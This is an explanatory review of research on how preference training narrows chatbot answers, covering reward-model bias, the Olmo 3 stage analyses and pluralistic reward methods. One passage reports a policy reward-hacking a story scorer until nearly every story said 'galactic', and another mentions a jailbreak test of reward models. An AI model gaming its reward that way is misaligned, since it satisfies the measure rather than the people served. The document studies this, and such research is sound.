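Chatbots do not usually give one answer 99.9999% of the time, partly because most training runs stop well before they reach the exact solution. A policy that has moved only part of the way may retain much of the reference model's variety, although, as Xiao and colleagues point out, early stopping leaves the biased target in place.

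In a test on creative requests, GX-Chen and colleagues found only a mild effect on diversity. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model against a reward model using two standard algorithms. The average number of meaningfully different answers per prompt was 4.01 before training, and 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other afterwards. Both changes were well within the margin of error. Diversity measured by embeddings fell from 0.220 to about 0.193, while the variety of word sequences rose. The base model had already been fine-tuned, so it may have had less variety to lose.

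The formulas also apply to whole texts rather than to the ideas readers notice in them. Thousands of wordings of the river metaphor might have almost the same score, so a policy could write a different sentence every time and still always use that metaphor. Slocum and colleagues trained a model with DPO at β = 0.1 and drew 128 solutions to each mathematics problem. Between 30% and 40% of the solutions repeated earlier ones, so most were new, but the repetition rate doesn't measure how many different methods the model used.

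Errors in the reward model can make outputs more alike than the raters' preferences alone would. Suppose two metaphors are equally good, but one scores 0.1 higher because the reward model had limited data. At β = 0.1, the error multiplies the reference model's odds of producing that metaphor rather than the other by 2.7, and at β = 0.01 by about 22,000. This is why Jiang and colleagues' concern about uneven scores for equally good answers matters. Random errors do not consistently favour familiar answers, but they can still lead the policy to repeat one arbitrary answer when others are just as good.

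Limited data affect DPO too. When a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the policy widens the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so training can push that ratio well beyond what a larger group of raters would support. The comparisons also don't determine the probabilities of answers outside the dataset. Xiao and colleagues cite studies in which DPO performed worse than reinforcement learning with a reward model, possibly because the answers in the dataset differ from those the policy later produces. The exact solution therefore doesn't reliably predict how much variety a particular DPO model will lose.

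### What a fair scorer would change

If a reward model had no typicality bias and made no errors, an ideal policy would keep the reference model's proportions among equally good metaphors, such as the earlier 50% for the river, 30% for the thief and 20% for the weaver.

Now suppose the weaver is slightly better and the fair scorer gives it a lead of 0.1. At β = 0.1, the weaver's share rises from 20% to 40%, just ahead of the river, and variety barely changes. At β = 0.01, it makes up 99.98% of the outputs. The policy is then as repetitive as one that always chooses the river, though it repeats the creative answer. With the typicality bias from the earlier example (α = 0.4), the river would instead score 0.27 above the weaver and make up almost all the outputs. A small β narrows the outputs in both cases, and the bias determines which metaphor they converge on.

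For contested answers, the result depends on what a fair score should represent. If it should reflect how people vote between two answers, even a perfectly accurate scorer turns a two-thirds majority into 99.9% of the outputs at β = 0.1. If it should reflect average satisfaction, the result can be very different. In the earlier case, S averaged 4 points and the three contested metaphors each averaged 5. With those averages as scores at β = 0.1, S would almost disappear, and each contested metaphor would make up about a third of the outputs.

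## How alike chatbot answers are, and which training stage narrows them

Real chatbots are less repetitive than the exact solution implies, but they still repeat themselves on open-ended requests, and models from different companies often repeat one another. How severe the repetition appears depends on how it is measured. Determining how much of it comes from preference training is even harder, because a finished chatbot has gone through several training stages and few companies release the intermediate models.

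### Fifty answers to each of a hundred prompts

To measure the repetition, Jiang and colleagues picked 26,070 requests that allow many good answers from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 58% of the requests asked for creative content and 15% for brainstorming. They gave 100 representative requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25.

Each model answered each prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a top-p of 0.9 limits each token to the smallest set of most likely candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. The average embedding similarity within a set of 50 answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of the sets and 0.9 in 44%.

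Jiang and colleagues call these settings maximally aggressive, since higher temperatures tend to produce incoherent text. But top-p sampling itself removes some variety. If "river" has 92% of the probability after "Time is a", it fills the 90% quota alone, and the model can never choose another word. The results therefore reflect both the models and the sampling rule. The team also tried min-p, which adapts the cut-off to the model's confidence, at a temperature of 2. Extreme repetition fell, but similarity still exceeded 0.8 in 61% of cases.

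Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between pairs ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models gave identical mottos for a self-help page, but this is less surprising because both were Qwen models.

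In another test, the researchers pooled all 1,250 answers to a prompt, found the 50 that were most alike and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the 50 would come from about 22 models, as in a random draw. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 independent writers.

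### One dominant metaphor

Jiang and colleagues report that the answers about time formed two clusters in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, a large one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and twelve topics, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, and capturing 90% took between 60 and 110 dimensions. Three clustering methods found from 4 to 52 clusters, depending on the method, its settings and the topic. The exact number means little because the results vary so much, but none of the methods found only two.

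Labelling each answer by what it compares time to is more informative. Jiang's team shared 2,150 of its original answers, written by 43 models with public weights, and Schaeffer's team had a language model label them. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, a thief in 4.5% and some form of weaving in 3.3%. *Artificial Hivemind* was therefore wrong about the second cluster, weaving, but the river cluster is even more dominant than its description suggests.

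Schaeffer and colleagues prefer to describe the answers as one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones. They counted 144 different metaphors in the original answers, or 78 after excluding one model that replied with brainstorming lists. They think the tail matters because it shows that models can already produce alternatives, which a different prompt might bring out.

However, the rarer metaphors are less widespread than they sound. In the team's sample of 750 answers, 26 of the 37 metaphors appeared only in answers that offered the user several, and five of the 15 models wrote most of those lists. Such a list gives the user a choice, but it is still repetitive if the chatbot offers the same four metaphors every time. Among the answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river.

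Time also produced the least varied answers within each model of the twelve topics, which included love, silence and the Internet, so it overstates how alike answers are in general. Across all twelve, the labelling model could classify four-fifths of the answers, and the most common idea accounted for 48% of those. That is a lot of repetition, but much less than the 80% or 90% of answers about time that mention a river.

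Jiang and colleagues concede some of this, writing that the division into rivers and weavers may oversimplify creative expression and that embedding similarity may miss some kinds of variety. They still claim that the remedy has to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling rule cannot support that claim. The objection is fair to a point, but Jiang and colleagues also give a practical reason, that users should not have to find the right settings themselves.

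### How similar two different ideas look

Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers with different ideas, which is a stricter baseline than the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Jiang and colleagues report average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models. The lowest averages are weak evidence of shared ideas, because answers with different ideas score about the same. An average of 0.82 is harder to explain without shared ideas.

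Some excess similarity remains under the stricter baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues note that 61% of the Hivemind pairs had a similarity above 0.8 under min-p sampling, compared with 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas, so high similarity was two to three times as common as it would be if every pair had different ideas. This ratio is only a rough guide because the 61% describes answers from the same model, while the baseline draws on a pool of 43 models. In addition, Jiang and colleagues refer to pairs of answers in their text, but the chart they cite appears to show averages for whole sets.

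Another weakness of averages is that quite different sets of answers can have the same average similarity. Suppose that every answer in one set uses the river and that pairs have an average similarity of 0.80. In a second set, 80% of the answers use the river and each of the rest has its own idea. Both answers use the river in 64% of pairs from the second set. If those pairs average 0.86 and all the others average 0.70, the overall average is again 0.80, although one answer in five is original.

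The repetition is undisputed. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, which included models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, about what Jiang and colleagues had found with older models.

### Comparisons with people

Neither team could say whether people would give more varied answers. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people given the same prompt might well choose it often. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of human answers to three prompts but didn't use them because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

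In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Wenger and Kenett (2026) compared language models with people on other creative tasks and found that the models' answers resemble one another far more than people's do. According to the preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), they recruited 102 people online and tested seven models, each from a different developer. The people and models took three standard tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the Alternative Uses Test, they listed creative uses for objects such as a fork or a hammer. In Forward Flow, they started from a given word and kept writing the next word that came to mind. In the Divergent Association Task, they listed ten words as unrelated to one another as possible.

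The researchers turned each list into one embedding and measured its distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from every other respondent's list for the same item. They also scored the originality of each respondent's answers separately, using the distance in meaning between the answers and the prompt or between the words in a list.

| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people | Originality of models | Originality of people |
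|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 0.711 | 0.696 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 0.603 | 0.637 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.753 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, scoring slightly higher on two tests and lower on the third. But the models' answers were much more alike than the people's on all three tests, so you can't tell from one good answer whether another model would have given the same one.

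Some of the gap between people and models on the Alternative Uses Test came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only the one-word uses, the gap fell from 0.28 to 0.14, which was still large relative to the variation within each group. Their extremely small p-values overstate the certainty, because seven models make only 21 pairs per item and every list appears in several of those pairs.

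Online participants may have used chatbots, but that would have made the human answers more alike and the gap smaller, so it can't explain the result. Wenger and Kenett also compared their participants' answers with data that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots became common, and found roughly similar variety. Instructing the models to be as novel and bold as possible raised the distance between their answers on the Alternative Uses Test to 0.576, still well short of the human figure.

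The models date from 2024, and lists of words differ greatly from metaphors or stories. Wenger and Kenett cite two studies of longer texts. In a comparison by Moon, Green and Kushlev, college essays by GPT models contributed fewer new ideas than essays by people. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, writers who had help from a chatbot produced stories that were individually more creative but more similar to one another.

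All these comparisons involve finished chatbots, so they cannot show when in training the sameness arose.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues could trace the narrowing through training because Olmo 3's developers published the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. The team tested 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic to short stories, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. Their main measure was the average embedding distance between the answers.

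They followed three lines of models trained from the same base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both lines are trained with SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning (RL). The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO. The table gives each stage's effect in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

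| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses no comparisons between answers, narrowed answers the most in both model lines. The Think models were trained on about 2.3 million worked answers from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A model trained only on examples from two similar models learns little beyond the range those two cover.

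SFT can also restore variety. The Instruct line starts from the Think model after SFT and trains it on about 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. This second round recovered a median of 40% of the variety that the first had removed, which is why the table shows a smaller loss. More variety is not always better, though. Skobelev and colleagues treat too much of it, or over-dispersion, as a fault to correct alongside mode collapse.

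DPO is the only stage in the table that learns from preferences, and its effect differed greatly between the two lines. The Instruct model still had 62% of the base model's variety when DPO began, and lost more than a third of what remained. The Think model had 38% left and lost about a tenth of that. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's answers are already nearly identical, the preferred and rejected texts are both close to what it would write anyway, so training on them changes little. This explanation is plausible, but the two lines also used partly different preference pairs, and the study had no runs that differed only in the starting model. DPO slightly increased variety on a few mathematics and code tasks.

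The final RL stage used verifiable rewards, so its small effects are not evidence about scorers trained on human taste. The DPO figures don't purely reflect human taste either, because GPT judged some of the Instruct pairs. No stage in the study optimises against a separate reward model. The Instruct line does show that preference training can remove a substantial share of the variety left after SFT.

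The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their variety even though they trained without a KL penalty. The rewards largely explain this apparent conflict with the theory of optimisation. A checker gives every correct answer the same reward, so there are no score gaps between correct answers for training to amplify, and nothing in the training rewarded good stories. The kind of reward also mattered, as the model trained on checkable instructions kept 99% of its variety, while one trained on code kept 88%.

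RL-Zero's variety came with lower quality. Its models solved 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. They wrote stories that a judge liked no better than the base model's. A model that has changed little will keep most of its variety, so RL-Zero's variety does not show that RL could match the other lines' quality while losing less variety.

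These averages come from one model family at one size. The team sampled every stage at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens more than the temperature of 1 recommended for the base model. Using the same temperature keeps the comparison between stages fair, but the absolute amounts of variety would differ at another temperature.

### Why studies blame different stages

Earlier researchers disagreed about which training stage causes the loss. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF made outputs less varied than SFT did, both across repeated answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. Their result helped make RLHF the main suspected cause.

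Karouzos and colleagues list several later findings that are hard to reconcile. Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop in diversity at DPO when models wrote narratives, O'Mahony and colleagues found it at the reward step in creative tasks, and Dang and colleagues attributed the loss of diversity in reasoning tasks to SFT.

The studies disagree partly because they start measuring at different stages of training, and all of them could be right about the models they tested. A study that starts with the SFT model cannot detect variety lost earlier. In the Instruct line, such a study would show DPO removing 37% of the variety but would miss the larger loss before it. In the Think line, it would show almost no effect from DPO, which might suggest that preference training is harmless.

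Some of the narrowing that appears during SFT may also have originated in another model's preference training. Olmo 3's Instruct examples came partly from GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. If that training had narrowed GPT-4's answers, Olmo would pick up the narrowness during SFT, and it would appear in the table as an SFT loss. Nobody has measured how much of the 38 points arose this way.

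Training on other models' answers would also help explain why different companies' chatbots resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination from synthetic text as possible causes, and they noticed that OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen models tended to resemble even models outside their own families. Models from both companies, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B, served as teachers for Olmo 3. This is suggestive, but popular teachers might resemble other models for other reasons, such as training on many of the same web pages.

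Wenger and Kenett found something similar within one model family. Five Llama models from Meta had an average distance of 0.441 on the Alternative Uses Test, almost the same as the 0.445 for models from different developers. If each company's raters and instructions were the main influence, models from the same company should be clearly more alike. The sample was small, and Wenger and Kenett believe the full distribution shows slightly less variety within the family. Still, much of the similarity seems to come from something the companies have in common.

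The similarity across companies could come from the pretraining text. English prose often compares time to a river, so a base model may favor that metaphor before any fine-tuning. Base models are still more varied than the chatbots built from them. Karouzos and colleagues found this throughout Olmo 3, and West and Potts (2025) make the same point in the title of *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. A reasonable reading is that pretraining largely determines which answer is the most common and fine-tuning makes it more dominant. Under the exact solution, equal rewards preserve the river metaphor's lead over the weaver metaphor, and a typicality bias increases it. Both can happen without the companies sharing any preference data.

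The *Artificial Hivemind* results cannot test this reading because Jiang and colleagues have not yet tried their prompts on models that haven't been trained to follow instructions, a step they list as future work.

Karouzos and colleagues do rule out another explanation, that writing out the reasoning first forces the Think models into similar answers. When they made the models answer without it, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on a harder set of geometry problems, but the final answers became hardly any more varied, although stories showed a small increase. They conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights and cannot be reversed solely by changes made when the model is used. Removing the reasoning is only one such change, however, and Schaeffer and colleagues did raise measured diversity by changing the prompt.

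### How much of the narrowing is a loss

Some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from mistakes. If the model answers an arithmetic problem correctly half the time and gives a different wrong answer each time it fails, training it to be right every time will make its answers more alike without removing anything useful.

Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers to separate the loss of variety among correct answers from the narrowing caused by removing errors. They measured the average distance between all of a model's outputs, then between only the correct ones. Suppose the first distance falls from 0.30 to 0.10 during training and the second falls from 0.22 to 0.10. The total drop is 0.20 and the drop among correct answers is 0.12, so 60% of the narrowing is a loss of variety among correct answers. The other 40% comes from removing errors.

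| Task | Share of narrowing found among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The share therefore depends heavily on the task. Even the low figure for HumanEval may not reflect some loss of variety, because programs that do the same thing in different ways can have similar embeddings. When the team compared the structure of correct programs directly, the Think model's programs looked more uniform than the base model's, though the figures the team quotes for the two models come from different benchmarks.

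Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, interpreted the loss of diversity largely as quality control. Karouzos and colleagues reply that this is right for some tasks and wrong for others. They also cite work by Shypula and colleagues, who counted variety only among high-quality outputs and found more of it in preference-tuned models. A base model may write very different answers, but little of that variety is useful if few of the answers are good.

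Even when a question has only one right answer, narrowing can limit the benefit of voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate. If a model consistently gives the misconception, sampling more answers only repeats it.

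Questions about values have no checker to separate errors from legitimate disagreement. On PRISM, whose prompts include contested topics, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety. Some of the missing answers were probably incoherent, and others may have expressed views that a minority of users hold. Karouzos and colleagues note that their measures cannot identify which perspectives disappeared. A model's answers could vary widely and still omit a viewpoint, or cover every viewpoint while sounding monotonous.

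Creative writing shows the sharpest conflict between quality and variety. The team asked for stories using prompts from WritingPrompts, a fiction dataset. The average distance between a model's stories fell by 63% in both the Think and Instruct lines, and the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different stories among 16, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Yet the finished models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons. No model in the study both kept the base model's variety and wrote clearly better stories.

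The Think model's stories on these prompts became more alike in meaning even as their wording became much more varied. Its score on a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A third measure, based on contradictions between texts, suggests that the stories still differed in what happened, but it is a weak test for fiction because two stories with the same plot can contradict each other on details such as who was in the room.

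There is reason for some caution about the 97% win rate too. GPT-4.1 mini picked the winners, not people, and such general-purpose judges were only slightly better than chance at recognising the more creative of two texts on WritingPreferenceBench. The opponent was also weak, because a base model has not learned to respond to requests and may stray from the prompt or fail to finish the story. Beating it shows that the trained models wrote more competent stories, but not that they wrote more creative ones.

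A comparison between two stories also can't penalise repetition, because the judge never sees the model's other 15 stories. A model that had memorised one excellent story for each prompt could win just as often. Whether the lost variety matters depends partly on how many people use the model. Suppose that one in ten of the base model's stories is worth reading. A user who asks for 16 will get one or two good ones from the base model, or 16 competent variations on two or three stories from the trained model, and most users would prefer the variations. If 1,000 people each ask for one story, the base model would give about 100 of them something good, perhaps with little overlap. The trained model would satisfy nearly everyone, but many of them might get much the same story.

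## Reward models that keep disagreement or judge creativity

A better reward model can change which answers preference training favours, but it cannot restore all the lost variety, because supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's answers before that stage. Some researchers have built reward models that record how far raters disagree, some have trained them specifically on stories, and others correct a standard score for a known bias. Most of this work measures how well a reward model predicts people's choices, and much less of it measures how varied the resulting answers are.

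### A spread of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda-count result, also proposed an alternative scorer, which they call distributional preference learning. It trains on ordinary comparisons, with no record of who made them, but gives each answer a distribution of scores. In one version the output is a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted choice is

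P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap measured in standard deviations into a probability. Another version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent an answer that people either love or hate.

The spread of scores cannot be estimated from one pair of answers. If two-thirds of raters prefer one answer, the gap between the mean scores could be 0.43 with a combined spread of 1, or 0.86 with a combined spread of 2. Comparing an answer with many others gives more information about its spread. Suppose the weaver metaphor's mean score is 2 points above that of a dull metaphor that everyone scores alike. The weaver metaphor would win 98% of comparisons if its spread were 1, but only 75% if its spread were 3. So if a good answer loses unexpectedly often, raters probably disagree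 about it.

In the team's simulation, the scorer gave wide distributions to the contested options. On HH-RLHF, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores the answers' text explains. For the mean-and-variance version, that share was 0.89 with the helpfulness labels and 0.77 with the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 with both, so the conflict between the two criteria showed up as extra spread.

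Predicting the spread affects the policy only if training uses it. A policy trained on the mean alone has the same exact solution as before and still concentrates on the answer with the highest mean. In the jailbreak test, when the team ignored the spread, the two distributional scorers rated the harmful answer higher on 30.5% and 32.1% of prompts, compared with 25.1% for the standard scorer. The rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4% when the team scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by two percentage points for one scorer and did not fall for the other.

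That caution is sensible for dangerous requests, but it would make metaphors blander. Suppose S has a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.2, while a contested metaphor has a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 0.8. If the reference model produces them equally often, a policy trained on the means at β = 0.1 makes the contested metaphor about 150 times as likely as S. The bottom 1% points are 0.53 for S and −0.36 for the contested metaphor, and training on those instead makes S nearly 8,000 times as likely as the contested metaphor. A developer could use a high percentile to favour answers that some people love, but the policy would again concentrate on whichever answer scored highest.

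### Reward functions that match the split

Any mean or percentile reduces the spread to one number. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) avoid this by training several reward functions and a separate policy for each. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of reward functions that prefer the first answer equals the share of raters who prefer it. Training needs the raters' shares but not their identities.

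The team proves that a set whose size is proportional to 1/ε can keep the average squared error below ε. Random sampling shows why a small set can be enough. If a developer could copy the complete preferences of k randomly chosen raters, the expected squared error for a pair with a true share p would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five reward functions would then typically be within 10 percentage points of the true split, however large the population. But the developer sees only scattered comparisons, and the team proves that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The practical method is approximate. It adds one reward model at a time and trains each on the error that the existing set still makes.

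These sets had a lower calibration error than the best possible single ranking. That is a modest test, because a single ranking counts as predicting 100% or 0% for every pair, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry score can predict a two-thirds split exactly. The sets' advantage is that they can lead to several different policies.

In the earlier example with four metaphors, three reward functions, each matching one group's preferences, reproduce every split. With a small β, the policy trained on each function gives that group's favourite nearly every time. A system that picks one of these policies at random for each request would so produce X, Y and Z about a third of the time each, whereas the single scorer led to S 99.7% of the time at β = 0.1. Halpern and colleagues recommend random selection for creative work such as stories. They also suggest showing users one answer from each policy, choosing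 the policy that suits the user's stated preference, or merging the answers into one, though merging would lose the variety again.

Calibration alone does not determine how varied the answers will be. The following three rankings, with equal weight, match the same pairwise votes:

- S, X, Y, Z
- S, Y, Z, X
- Z, X, Y, S

A system built on these would produce S two thirds of the time, Z a third of the time, and X and Y almost never. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can explain the same comparisons, so they aim for any calibrated set and do not claim to recover the real groups.

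They also prove that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population while limiting the damage to calibration. They worry that such a function might endorse behaviour most people would reject. But a reward function for an uncommon literary taste would also disagree with most raters, so removing it could eliminate some of the system's most original answers.

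### Rewards for a particular user or group

A reward model can learn one person's taste if the developer knows which comparisons came from that person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses an encoder to turn a few comparisons from one user into a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that summarises the user's taste. The reward model receives z along with the answer, so the same metaphor can score differently for different users. Training rewards accurate predictions of each user's choices and penalises distributions that stray far from a common starting point. The policy also receives z, so one model can serve many users.

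The distribution over z is wide when the system has little information about someone, and the researchers use that width to choose the most informative questions to ask. They report that their reward models predicted preferences 10% to 25% better than existing methods on language datasets with conflicting users. They tested the effect on behaviour in simulated robot tasks, where performance improved, but neither result measures the variety of a chatbot's answers.

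They point out that the learned scale of the rewards can vary greatly from user to user. A user whose rewards have a large scale would get more repetitive answers, just as if β were smaller. To keep the scales similar, the team uses a bounded measure of reward based on how often an answer would win a comparison.

Even with well-scaled rewards, a personalised policy can keep giving a user the same answer. If a user's reward is 0.4 higher for the weaver than for the river, and the reference model produces both equally often, that user gets the weaver 98% of the time at β = 0.1. Another user might always get the river. Both metaphors still appear across the population, but someone who returns for a second idea is likely to get the first one again.

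*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) keeps one policy for everyone but trains it to raise the reward of the worst-served group. Whether this increases variety depends on how strongly raters prefer their first choice to their second. In the four-metaphor example, an equal mixture of X, Y and Z gives every group an average of 5 points. If every group gives S, its second choice, 8 points, the best policy for the worst-served group is to always produce S. If every group gives S only 4 points, the mixture is better. The developer can't tell from the comparisons alone which case applies.

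In a small experiment, the method trained a language model to satisfy a majority and a minority, one of which wanted positive sentiment and the other short responses. The trained model's responses were both positive and short. This is a good result for fairness, but the model achieved it by giving one kind of answer that suited both groups, which is also how S wins.

### Scorers trained on stories

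Other reward models are designed to judge creative work, because general-purpose ones fail to recognise good writing. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a generative reward model that reads character profiles, the plot so far, an outline and two possible continuations. It writes an analysis of their coherence, originality and emotional engagement, then picks the better one.

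The team at Alibaba started with more than 4,000 pairs judged by professional screenwriters. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reasoning for each pair, and the team first trained the scorer on about 1,400 cases where Gemini's verdict matched the screenwriter's in both presentation orders. They then used the remaining human judgements for reinforcement learning, along with pairs that several models had labelled the same way. This last filter favours consensus because it removes any pair on which the models disagreed.

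On 500 test pairs, the largest version agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size. But another scalar scorer, which Fein and colleagues trained on a much larger set of Reddit stories, reached 78% on its own test, so the amount and kind of training data may matter as much as the written reasoning.

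To train a story writer, the system samples a group of continuations, picks one at random as a reference, and gives each of the others +1 if the scorer ranks it above the reference and −1 if not. On 300 new prompts, human judges preferred the trained model's stories to those of its SFT version in 72.4% of cases and to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1%. The most informative comparison was between two training runs that differed mainly in the scorer. Judges preferred the stories from the run with the generative scorer 62.7% of the time.

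These are substantial gains in quality, but Li and colleagues report no comparison of several stories written for the same prompt. Their training gives more weight to successful outputs that the model generated with low confidence, and less to those it generated with high confidence. This could slow the drift towards answers that are already common, but the effect can't be checked without repeated samples.

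*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also from Alibaba, uses a pairwise scorer that writes criteria suited to the request, then a critique, then a score from 0 to 10 for each of the two answers. During training, the policy writes a group of answers to a prompt, and one chosen at random serves as the reference. Answers that beat it receive +1 and the rest −1. The system skips a prompt if the results are too lopsided, since a very strong or weak reference provides little information about the other answers.

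The pairwise scorer chose the preferred text in only 57.5% of creative-writing pairs, against 64.7% for the team's scalar model, which had much more training data. Yet the policy trained with the pairwise scorer scored 3.84 on the in-house writing test. The policy trained with the scalar model scored 2.83, and its answers had degenerated into gibberish. The pairwise policy also wrote far less self-justification, with an average length of 58 against 417. Accuracy on fixed pairs was a poor predictor of a scorer's value in training, as it was for the story judges that Raychev and colleagues tested.

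The human comparison deserves more weight than the in-house test, which another reward model graded. The human comparison used policies that started from an SFT model. Over 166 requests, people preferred the pairwise-trained policy to the scalar-trained one 28 times, preferred the scalar-trained one 18 times and called the other 120 a tie. That difference could easily be due to chance. The pairwise-trained policy's advantage over the SFT model, 47 wins to 13, is much clearer.

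Jia and colleagues do not report how varied the answers were, and their reward could reduce that variety. The reward records only which answer wins each comparison, not by how much. If the scorer consistently rates the river answer slightly above the weaver answer, the river answer gets +1 and the weaver answer −1, just as if the river answer were far better. A pairwise reward can therefore turn a small preference into the largest possible difference in reward before β has any effect.

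A recent experiment shows that training against a capable story scorer can severely narrow what a policy writes. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model on the LitBench prompts, using a Bradley–Terry model trained on human preferences between stories as the only reward. The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the policy's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Reddit readers presumably liked some stories set in space, and optimisation spread that feature to nearly every story.

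### Correcting a biased score

If a developer knows what a scorer overvalues, one option is to subtract it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues' equation suggests such a correction for typicality bias. It writes the reward as true quality plus α log π₀(y | x), so a developer with an estimate a of the bias could train on

r(x, y) − a log π₀(y | x)

For equally good answers, the power in the exact solution changes from 1 + α/β to 1 + (α − a)/β. The table applies this to the earlier example, with a true bias of 0.4, β = 0.1 and three equally good metaphors.

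| Estimate subtracted (a) | Power | River | Thief | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.6 | −1 | 19% | 32% | 48% |

A perfect estimate restores the reference model's proportions. If the estimate is too high by more than β, the power becomes negative, and being improbable under the reference model then makes an answer more probable under the policy. In the last row, an absurd metaphor with a reference probability of one in a million would be more common than the weaver unless its true quality were at least 1.2 lower. β is typically 0.1 or less, so even a small overestimate can cause this reversal. The tolerance grows with the length of the answer if the bias follows the average log-probability per token. The estimate may also partly reflect clarity, in which case subtracting it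 would penalise clear writing.

Correcting a reward model for length risks overcorrection in practice. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character on an existing reward model. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% on pairs where the better answer was shorter, and fell from 95.1% to 93.5% where it was longer. On RM-Bench, a test of sensitivity to style, a more flexible length correction raised accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% when the better answer was plainer in style, but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% when the better answer was more elaborate.

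The researchers' own method finds the artificial neurons whose activity tracks length, bold text and other surface features, and fixes their activity at a typical value. It largely avoided such losses but also had a much smaller effect. On pairs where the correct choice was shorter, the same model's accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. In principle, a developer could use the same method to look for neurons that track typicality, but typicality is harder to isolate than bold text because it depends on everything that makes a sentence probable.

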